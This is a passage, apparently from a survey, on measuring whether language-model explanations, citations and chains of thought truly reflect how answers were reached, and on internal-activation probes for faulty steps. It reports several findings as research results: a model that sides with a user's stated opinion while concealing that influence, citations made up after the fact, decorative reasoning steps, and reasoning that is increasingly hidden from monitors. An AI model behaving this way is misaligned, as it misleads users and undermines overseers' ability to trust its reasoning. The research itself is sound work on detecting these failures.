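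In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit, and it also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit of $100,000, which is true and cites the right regulation. These are the results of acting on three possible explanations:

| Reason given | What the family changes | New decision |
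|---|---|---|
| Assets above the limit | Assets | Denied, because of the home |
| Ownership of a home | Home | Denied, because of the assets |
| Both | Both | Approved |

Suppose that R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ are the independent reasons for a denial. Each is a smallest possible set of facts that guarantees the denial, leaving out the facts that define what the person is asking for. If C is the set of facts that the explanation cites, then some change to those facts can reverse the decision if and only if

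C shares at least one fact with every Rᵢ

Here R₁ contains only the assets and R₂ only the home, so an explanation that cites only the assets includes nothing from R₂. If all the reasons shared a fact, citing that fact would be enough.

The study used seven sets of rules, covering food assistance, public housing, student aid and access to computer systems. In six of them, at least 95% of denials with several independent reasons had no single reason that was enough. The seventh differed because its reasons shared a fact.

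Twenty models wrote explanations for these denials. For denials with more than one reason, the five commercial models cited enough facts to reverse 92% to 99%, while the smallest open models did so for 23% to 70%. The task became harder as the number of reasons grew, and the commercial models averaged 84% on denials with four or more. When asked for every rule that caused the denial, the 14 open models that had scored below 90% improved by 14 to 61 percentage points.

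These rates are generous because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would work, even a change not included in the explanation. In another test, three small models generated explanations with exact changes for people to make. Between 25% and 34% of these explanations passed, but following the advice as written worked only 17% to 21% of the time.

Arunkumar V also asked three judge models to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings poorly distinguished explanations that could reverse the denial from those that could not, with an AUC-ROC of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The judges had little reason to mark down Gemma's explanation, since everything in it is true. When the judges were asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, the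 AUC-ROC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The failure does not depend on weak judges. A direct calculation of whether each explanation gave a true reason scored 0.49 on denials with several reasons. For the small open models, the same calculation scored 0.93 on denials with one reason, where a true reason is usually all the person needs.

### Did the answer come from the cited passage?

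A citation implies that the answer came from the cited passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the passage supports the statement, and *faithful* if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a passage that confirms it. If the answer came from the model's training and the model added the passage afterwards, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The paper calls this *post-rationalisation*. A faithful citation would have the same text, so checking the citation against its source cannot detect post-rationalisation.

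The obvious counterfactual test is to remove the passage. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for this:

score = P(claim when the passage is present) − P(claim when the passage is removed)

If the model answers Berlin 99% of the time with the passage and 98% without it, the score is 0.01, so the answer hardly depends on having the passage. But a low score does not prove that the model ignored the passage when it was there. Without it, the model may have got the answer from another passage or from memory, just as owning a home was enough to keep the family's application denied.

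Altering the passage can be more informative. If the passage now names Munich and the model answers "Munich", the model is relying on the passage. If the model still answers "Berlin", it may have ignored the passage, or read it and detected the error. To allow for the second possibility, Wallat and colleagues require that altering the relevant information change either the answer or the way the model reaches it. A change in how the model reaches its answer may not be visible from outside.

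Their experiment tested a different condition, that adding irrelevant words to a passage should not make a model cite it. They copied a few words from a model's answer into another passage and asked the question again. Command R+, a model designed to answer from sources, cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when it was on the right topic but previously uncited. The 57% figure comes from one model released in 2024 and from passages the researchers had altered to get the model to cite them, though *The Deterministic Horizon* presents it as an upper figure for current systems in general.

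In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment in September 2026 with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. The model answered each question from five passages and ended every sentence with one citation. A program then copied four consecutive words from a sentence to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite, leaving the original source available. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker in a Batman film. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

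The control measures how often the model would cite the passage without the added words:

effect of the added words = P(cites passage with the words) − P(cites passage without them)

In the main test, the second term is zero by design. Taking the words away restores the original input, and the program had chosen a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence. These are the results:

| Questions | Citations that moved to the altered passage |
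|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That fits two of the three sets, but the combined rate for all three is 12.9%, or about one in eight.

Another version of the test added the words to a passage that the program had selected because the answer already cited it for a different sentence. The model therefore cited the passage somewhere in its answer 100% of the time in the control, which left out the added words. With the added words, it cited the passage 79% to 90% of the time, which would look like very frequent post-rationalisation without the control.

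Other teams had trained three search agents from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that their experiment would probably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points.

A citation that moves does not prove post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites the altered passage, because that passage contains the claim's words. The test also shows only how the model chose its citation. The model may have learned from the article that Ledger played the Joker, then looked for matching words when it had to name a source.

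### Following a bad rule consistently

A model can pass all of these faithfulness tests and still reason badly. Chen and colleagues introduce their measure with the example of a model that says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". This explanation implies that the model will also say penguins can fly. If it does, it gets a perfect precision score because the explanation predicted its answer, even though the rule is false.

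Training on such a test improves the model's report of its reasoning but may not improve the reasoning. Hase and Potts state that their method is neutral about what counts as good evidence. One of their prompts asked whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a doughnut that her husband had said he was saving, and added that the user thought it was acceptable. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user, and its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but not the opinion's influence on the answer. After training, the model argued that most people would consider the act unacceptable, then wrote that it would change its answer to match the user's view. The explanation had become faithful, but the model still gave the same answer for the same bad reason.

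Changing the question can also help expose a bad rule if the questioner knows the right answer. Suppose a model has explained that a gas is noble because it is colourless, and is then asked about nitrogen, which is also colourless. It can call nitrogen a noble gas, which follows the rule but is false, or deny it, which is true but contradicts the explanation. Either reply reveals a problem, but asking about neon would not, because the rule happens to give the right answer there. The method therefore depends on finding a case where the rule fails.

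## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A researcher can also change the written reasoning while keeping the question the same. Suppose a model writes "Helium is colourless, so it is a noble gas" and then gives that answer. The researcher deletes or alters the sentence and has the model answer again. If the answer stays the same, the sentence may be a *decorative step*, one with little or no causal effect on the answer. If the answer changes, the model was using the sentence, even though its argument is invalid.

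### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four tests of this kind:

- **Early answering.** Cut the chain off after a given sentence and ask for the answer.
- **Adding mistakes.** Replace one sentence with a mistaken version, have the model write the rest of the chain, and ask for the answer.
- **Paraphrasing.** Reword the beginning of the chain and have the model write the rest.
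- **Filler.** Replace the whole chain with rows of dots.

Early answering and adding mistakes test whether the model had already settled on its answer. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss. Filler tests whether the model benefits just from processing more text before it answers. In experiments with a 175-billion-parameter model, paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals and filler did not improve accuracy, so neither the exact wording nor the extra text explained why reasoning helped.

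In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%, the correct option. After a second model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning chain, the first model continued from the mistake and got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

To score a set of questions, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often a shortened or corrupted chain led to the same answer as the original, then measured the area above that curve. A score of 0 means that the answer never changed. These are the results for four of the eight sets:

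| Questions | Correct without a chain | Correct with a chain | Early-answering score | Adding-mistakes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model depended most on its chain of reasoning on the tasks where it did worst without one. The accuracy gained from the chain predicted this dependence less well. On LogiQA, the chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the model's answers depended on it more than they did in any other dataset except AQuA. Larger models depended less on their chains for most tasks. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) still uses the same four tests, but to compare languages with more and less available text.

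### Resampling from one sentence

Early answering can miss the effect of a sentence that starts a calculation, because the result appears only later in the chain. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish its reasoning. They score a sentence in four stages:

1. Keep the chain up to and including the sentence, and generate 100 continuations.
2. Remove the sentence, and generate 100 continuations from the point just before it.
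3. From the second group, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of clearly different meaning, since the model may otherwise write the same thing again.
4. Compare the final answers of the two groups.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

importance = Σ P(a without the sentence) × ln [P(a without the sentence) / P(a with the sentence)]

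The sum runs over every answer a. Suppose 75% of continuations give the answer "19 bits" and 25% give "20 bits" with the sentence, and the percentages are reversed without it. The importance is then 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.75) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.25), or about 0.55. If the sentence made no difference, the importance would be 0.

In one real case, a model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits needs four bits, which gives 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the right answer is 19. In the thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Continuations that included this sentence were far more likely to reach 19. Forcing an immediate answer at that point did not reveal this effect, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

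The two methods also differed on which kinds of sentence mattered most. Calculations appeared to matter most with forced answers, but with resampling they had less influence than sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier idea, since calculations often follow almost automatically once the plan is in place. The main evidence comes from 20 chains by one 14-billion-parameter model, on ten problems chosen because the model solved them only some of the time. Resampling also takes a lot of computation, since these chains averaged 144 sentences.

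### Scoring decorative steps

A step can seem unimportant because the rest of the chain contains the same information. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) allow for this with a measure called the True-Thinking Score (TTS). They alter a step by making small changes to its numbers, cut the chain off there, and measure how much probability the model gives to its original answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. An invented example might give these probabilities:

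| Earlier steps | Original step | Altered step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The score is the average size of the two differences:

TTS = (|difference with earlier steps intact| + |difference with earlier steps altered|) / 2

Here the score is (0.01 + 0.40)/2, or 0.205. The model can reach the answer without the step when everything else is correct, but the step can still lead it to the answer when the earlier reasoning is wrong. Zhao and colleagues classify a step as decorative if its score is at most 0.005.

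On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this rule, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one case, Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in the steps before a correct self-check, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. This is better evidence that the check was decorative than a test in which the earlier steps are right, because a self-check then has little to correct.

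Zhao and colleagues tested the scores by deleting steps, and the results support them. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. But the method forces an answer immediately after each step, so it may score plans too low, such as the one to convert 66666 to decimal. Zhao and colleagues call their score a probe that may not capture every causal path.

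Decorative steps often come after the model has settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models typically move from changing guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the chain ends. Later steps don't change the probability of that answer. Stopping once the answer was stable shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

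### Making the model continue from an error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested what happens when a model has to build on a wrong step. They began with 7,691 reasoning chains of at least three steps in which Gemma-2-9B, a small model, had reached the correct answer. They altered one step about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there to an answer in a single continuation. Asking for the answer in a separate turn would have given the model a chance to solve the question from scratch.

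Some edits changed a number or swapped an operation, such as addition for subtraction. Others confidently asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, introduced a misleading analogy or contradicted a premise. Each of the 21,238 continuations fell into one of three categories: the model carried on correctly without mentioning the error (*bypass*), pointed out the error and recovered (*self-correction*), or reached a wrong answer (*error propagation*).

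| Questions | Original accuracy | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for Gemma, the more often the error propagated. Errors introduced early propagated in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for late ones.

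The division between bypass and self-correction is unreliable, because it changed greatly with the instructions given to the judge model that labelled the continuations. Error propagation is easier to identify. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed on it every time, and their verdicts matched the study's labels in 96.2% of cases. But the automatic scoring sometimes marked correct BIG-Bench Hard answers as wrong. In a random sample, people found error propagation in 24% of continuations from that set, compared with 44% in the study's labels. They found it in 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the datasets ranked in the same order but differed less.

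### Separating difficulty from the type of edit

Jia and Mu acknowledge a flaw in the main comparison. They edited numbers in the grade-school problems but text in the other two sets. The low rate of 3.9% might therefore mean that changing a number is a weak intervention, rather than that the problems are easy.

To separate the two explanations, Jia and Mu tried both types of edit on easy and hard arithmetic. The hard problems came from the multistep arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the rate of error propagation:

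| Type of edit | Grade-school mathematics | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of edit propagated more often on the harder problems, so the type of edit cannot explain the whole pattern. On the easy problems, the type of edit hardly mattered. The size of a numerical change also mattered little, since adding 1 to a number had nearly the same effect as more than doubling it.

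Jia and Mu also fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the model explained, and the type of edit accounted for 0.8%. But the type of edit mattered more in some settings. On multistep arithmetic, numerical edits propagated 45.9 percentage points more often than text edits, whereas on logic and counting tasks they propagated slightly less often. A changed number seems most likely to propagate when later steps use it in calculations.

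Jia and Mu consider the comparison across 29 MMLU subjects the cleanest. All the questions have four options and received the same kinds of edit, but error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts".

### Can small models stand for current ones?

The percentages are not reliable estimates for current models, because Jia and Mu tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and difficulty in their study is relative to the model. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and propagated errors more often (12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%). A stronger model may ignore errors on all three sets but follow them on problems near the limit of its ability, though the study did not test this.

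Training also matters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, propagated errors in only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases, even though it was less accurate than Gemma on every set. Many of the strongest current models are reasoning models, so this result may be more relevant to them than Gemma's is.

Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their chains of thought for most tasks, but among the newer models that Zhao and colleagues tested, larger ones generally wrote fewer decorative steps. The studies used different models, questions and tests, so they do not establish a general trend.

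### Requiring consistency as well as influence

A change in the answer shows that the edit had an effect, but the response may still be incoherent. For example, a model might follow a planted argument for option B through several paragraphs and then answer A without explaining why. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, therefore require two properties:

- **Consistency.** The reasoning, any explanation and the final answer all take the same position, or the model identifies the flaw that made it change position. This must hold both with and without the planted argument.
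- **Causal influence.** The planted argument changes the position of the model's later reasoning, its answer, or both.

The benchmark has 7,186 items in seven subjects. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, and the researchers inserted it at the start of the tested model's reasoning. They counted only cases in which the argument opposed the position the model had taken without it.

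Twelve openly available reasoning models failed at least one of the two requirements in 49.7% of cases. Most failures were inconsistencies after the planted argument. Only 24.2% of responses passed in programming and 28.1% in mathematics, compared with 70.2% in law. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to depart from a mathematical error to finish the solution, and often does so without acknowledging the change. Legal questions leave more room to argue coherently for different positions.

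Larger models did not always pass more often. Qwen3-32B passed 73.3% of the time and the smaller Qwen3-8B 42.0%, but gpt-oss-120b passed 27.5% of the time and the smaller gpt-oss-20b 32.1%. Training had a clearer effect in two families of small models. Imitating worked examples largely preserved the pass rate, but adding reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs such as correct answers, lowered it from 60.1% to 46.3% in one family and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. Accuracy had almost no relation to the pass rate once Han and colleagues allowed for differences between models and subjects, so it could not replace the test.

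Read literally, the benchmark counts some careful reasoning as unfaithful because of how it defines influence. If a model reads the planted argument, explains exactly what is wrong with it, and returns to its original position and answer, the response is consistent. But it fails the test of influence because neither the position nor the answer has changed.

The method is also hard to apply to commercial models because their developers often prevent outsiders from editing the reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the planted argument in a conversation instead, the models frequently treated it as something the user had written.

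### Comparing a step with a corrupted alternative

*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses corruption to make a judge model more discriminating, because a model that assesses its own chain tends to approve it. The method splits the chain after a step and has a model write a second continuation of the first part that contains a deliberate error. The judge then decides which continuation follows better from the first part. A model wrote both continuations in a similar style, so familiarity with the style should not favour either.

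The final score multiplies two quantities:

score = F × C

F is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the original continuation. C is the model's average confidence, over several trials, that the chain leads to the correct answer, with a negative verdict counted as 0. If the judge prefers the original in three of four comparisons, and three trials give values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0, then F is 0.75, C is about 0.57, and the score is about 0.43.

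One chain correctly answered that 1 raised to an enormous power is 1, but it included the irrelevant fact that any number to the power of 0 is 1, and it scored only 0.596. When Sun and colleagues used the scores to choose among several chains, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 78.7% with ordinary chain of thought to 86.6%. The gains were much smaller where accuracy was already high. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-14B improved only from 93.2% to 93.4%.

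F measures how well the steps fit together, not whether they produced the answer, so it is closer to a test of validity than to the measure of faithfulness that Sun and colleagues describe. A judge could still prefer an invalid original just because its conclusion is true.

### Does the test only find where the answer is written?

Many chains of thought end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that corruption tests on such chains largely measure whether the model copies that line.

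Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B complete solutions to grade-school problems. With intact solutions, it answered 97% correctly. Corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce accuracy, but corrupting the last third reduced it to 21%, a drop of 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by just 4 points. This suggests that most of the original drop came from corrupting the stated answer rather than the reasoning near the end.

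The pattern reversed on artificial problems whose solutions never stated the answer. There, corrupting the first third reduced the accuracy of another small model, Phi-3-mini, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third reduced it only to 70%.

A more direct test keeps the reasoning correct but makes the final line wrong:

| Model | Correct with the right final line | Correct with a wrong final line | Copied the wrong answer |
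|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The effect is much weaker in the larger models, although the difference in the table is exaggerated because the first three models were given a more strongly worded final line than the other two. With the ordinary wording, Qwen2.5-7B still copied the wrong answer 59% of the time, compared with 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. The largest model Garcia tested answered only 30% of the questions correctly without a solution, so it must usually have relied on the intermediate steps.

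Position matters as well as content. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the solution to a heading before the question, Qwen2.5-7B copied it only 2% of the time.

None of this implies that a model decides on its answer before it reasons. Garcia also stopped two small models partway through writing their own chains. Of the problems they eventually solved, they could answer only about 4% after the first step, and accuracy generally rose as they wrote more. A model can use its steps to work out an answer while writing, but rely mainly on the stated answer when it reads a finished chain.

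Garcia proposes three controls:

1. **Ask the question without the chain.** If the model does just as well, its resistance to corrupted steps reveals nothing about how it uses them.
2. **Record where the chain states the answer.** If it always does so in the same place, repeat the test without that statement.
3. **Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.** A test of one position cannot distinguish reliance on reasoning from reliance on the stated answer.

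Removing the answer line can itself cause errors. In one version, Garcia replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen2.5-7B then got the sign of the answer wrong on 94 of 100 problems. A neutral replacement avoided the sign errors, but accuracy before any corruption still fell from 60.6% to 27.3%. The clearest comparison for this model therefore uses the 76 problems it solved both with and without the answer line. On these problems, removing the line reduced the effect of corrupting the last third by a factor of about nine.

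The objection affects the earlier studies to different degrees. The sample chain in Lanham and colleagues' paper ends by naming the correct option, so cutting its last sentence removes the answer as well as some reasoning. Jia and Mu delete everything after the altered step, which removes any later statement of the answer. But some of their text edits state a wrong answer, so their numerical edits are better evidence that models follow the reasoning.

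Text edits may also overstate how much the answer depends on the written steps, because the model can detect and respond to an inconsistency in the altered chain. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares editing a step with changing the model's internal activity at that step while leaving the text alone. The tasks required following links between made-up words. In Qwen3-4B, editing the text changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases, compared with 76.9% for the internal change. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at about 20 percentage points.

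### Why influence and validity need separate checks

As with tests that change the question, a model can pass these tests and still reason badly. For example, it can pass RFEval by consistently following a flawed argument to a wrong answer. A step can also be valid without affecting the answer. If a model remembers an answer and then writes a correct derivation of it, altering the derivation will not change the answer, but a reader can still use the derivation to check the answer.

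A model that ignores a planted error may still depend on its written steps. It might silently correct "4 × 6 = 26" and continue with 24, which would be good reasoning. Jia and Mu would classify this as bypass, along with cases in which the model never used the step, because they can't be told apart from the final answer alone. They accept that the rate of bypass can be high even when the chain accurately describes the model's reasoning. An answer that follows the error is therefore clearer evidence that the model used the step than an unchanged answer is that it didn't.

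### Reasoning that is not written down

All these tests require a written step that can be altered. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues used a filler test to look for unwritten reasoning and found no benefit from extra processing alone, but that result covers one model on multiple-choice questions. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Altering the written steps can suggest that they did not produce an answer, but it cannot identify the unwritten reasoning that did.

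## Can a model's internal activity reveal a faulty step?

Measurements of a model's internal activity can predict wrong steps better than chance, and in two cases researchers used them to find and correct an error. But nearly all the evidence comes from small models, mostly doing calculations. A measurement that predicts errors may also reflect the difficulty of the question rather than a bad inference.

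### Activations, probes and attribution graphs

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations* for every token. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can record all the activations exactly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with brain imaging, in which each measurement averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

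A *probe* is a small program that learns to predict something from the activations. The simplest kind uses this formula:

P(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ converts the total into a probability. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which a probe of this kind learned to separate true statements from false ones. Such a probe would not expose the invalid argument about helium, because all its statements are true. A further difficulty is that a model's representation of validity may be mixed up with how believable the conclusion is, as *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) suggests.

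A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but not how the model uses it. An *attribution graph* traces influence between input tokens, internal components and possible next tokens, with arrows showing the estimated strength of each effect.

### Checking a step by how the model computed it

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used attribution graphs to build a system at Meta called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B in four stages:

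1. **Replace components.** Each layer contains a block of artificial neurons that transforms the activations. The researchers train a substitute, called a *transcoder*, to imitate each block. It has 131,072 *features*, only 128 of which are active at a time, so a single feature can correspond to something recognisable, such as multiplication.
2. **Build a graph.** A program traces which tokens and features influenced the model's output at the end of the step.
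3. **Describe the graph.** The program keeps the parts that account for about 80% of the influence, then calculates statistics such as the number of active features, their strength and how densely they connect.
4. **Classify the step.** A classifier trained on labelled steps uses these statistics to predict whether the step is wrong.

The tests covered arithmetic expressions, grade-school word problems, and logical expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". For the arithmetic and logical expressions, the researchers kept a label only if a judge model and a program agreed on it. For the word problems, a judge model alone assigned the labels, and people reviewed a subset. Like ProcessBench, the dataset has no labels for steps after the first error.

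The table gives each method's AUC-ROC, in percent, for separating wrong steps from correct ones, so guessing gives 50.

| Method | Logical expressions | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two simple probes | 53.6 | 54.4 | 56.0 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| CRV | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |

Even on arithmetic, CRV would raise many false alarms, because only 1.2% of the steps were wrong. To catch 95% of the errors, it would also flag 37.1% of the correct steps. In 1,000 steps, it would catch about 11 errors and raise about 366 false alarms. On word problems, it would flag 79.6% of the correct steps.

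CRV also transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on word problems, and one trained on logical expressions scored 44.4, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together gave 90.5 on arithmetic and 70.6 on word problems, but only 65.2 on logical expressions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning leave different patterns, so a developer would need labelled errors for each kind. The tests did not include verbal arguments like the one about helium. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compares the graphs behind correct and incorrect answers to questions about retrieved passages, but it labels only answers, not steps.

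### Two corrected errors

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to change the model's reasoning. The model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced it to a highly active last-layer feature that they associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

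In the other case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It correctly reached 41, then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gave the correct answer, −41.

These cases show that the chosen features influenced the steps, which a correlation alone could not show. But they are two selected examples, with no success rate or count of how often the same change would make a correct step wrong. People also had to interpret the features. The classifier uses statistics about the graph and does not identify which operation went wrong, so it can predict an error without explaining it.

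Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had much less success with a more general intervention. They trained a probe to predict whether a whole solution was wrong, then tried to correct two small models by removing the activation pattern that the probe associated with error. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points in all but one test. Replacing activations with those from a correct solution to the same problem lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, although in the exceptional test, on problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved only some of the time, removing the pattern raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. A general sign of error may be harder to use for repairs than a feature tied to one operation.

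### Stronger probes

CRV's advantage over probes depends partly on the kind of probe. The simple probes in the table used the average activations from one layer. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe that reads the activations from all layers at every token of a step and takes the surrounding context into account. This probe has fewer than 10 million parameters, while the process reward models it is compared with have up to 8 billion.

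Ni and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method catches more errors with fewer false alarms. Guessing scores about the same as the percentage of wrong steps. Their probe scored up to 67.3 on steps that Qwen3-8B wrote for grade-school problems, compared with 6.1 for guessing. CRV scored 14.3 on Llama's steps for problems from the same collection, compared with about 6.5 for guessing. The studies used different models and labels, so the comparison is rough, but it does not support the idea that detecting errors requires a graph.

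The probe also transferred better than CRV. After training only on mathematics, its best version averaged 66.7 on planning and general-knowledge questions, compared with 59.5 for the best process reward model. On mathematics, it scored slightly lower than that model (49.8 against 51.4).

These scores depend on a judge model, DeepSeek-R1, which labelled the test steps and had access to the right answers. Its labels matched human labels on 95% of a sample of steps from PRM800K and about 90% of steps in other subjects. The training labels came from DeepSeek-R1 or from the model under test. If a judge labels invalid steps with true conclusions as correct, a probe trained on those labels may learn to do the same, and a test that uses the same judge would score those mistakes as correct.

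### A faulty step or a hard question?

A probe can predict a wrong answer without detecting any particular mistake. Yuan and colleagues found that activations from the first step alone predicted whether Qwen2.5-3B's solution would be wrong, with an AUC-ROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on the step's text. They interpret this as the model detecting its errors and concealing them. But the model may not have made an error by then, and the activations may instead reflect how difficult the problem is for the model.

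To control for difficulty, the researchers compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. The probe gave wrong solutions higher error scores on average in all four ordinary models tested, though the difference was very small in one. In a reasoning model, correct solutions scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Difficulty therefore does not seem to explain the whole signal, but there is limited evidence that the models represent specific errors internally.

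Probes trained on a model's activations also outperform text classifiers by less when the text classifier is better. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave a classifier eleven features of the complete text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. The classifier predicted wrong answers with an AUC-ROC of 0.78 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, while a probe scored 0.81 for both.

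They then tested whether probes could locate the step at which a solution became unrecoverable, meaning the first step after which almost none of the model's continuations reached the right answer. To find this step, they had the model continue each solution from many points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they trained a probe to predict the step and tested it on 2,289 solutions to new problems. In ten runs, the probe never beat a rule that guessed a late step based only on the solution's length. Averaging several probes did beat the rule, but only under one of two training schemes.

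These labels, like Math-Shepherd's, measure how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is valid. They were also noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point. Subhnil and colleagues therefore do not rule out that a better probe could find the faulty step.

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) had more success locating the first error. Their method looked for unusual movement in the activations from one step to the next, and it outperformed other internal measurements on the kinds of data it was trained on. The version that used correctness labels transferred well to other models and datasets, but the version that could work without them did not.

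### Information that a model has but may not use

In February 2026, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combined internal measurements with corrupted steps, as Jia and Mu did with probes on Gemma-2-9B. They changed one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the effect on the model's confidence in the right answer:

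loss of confidence = (M₁ − M₂) / |M₁| × 100

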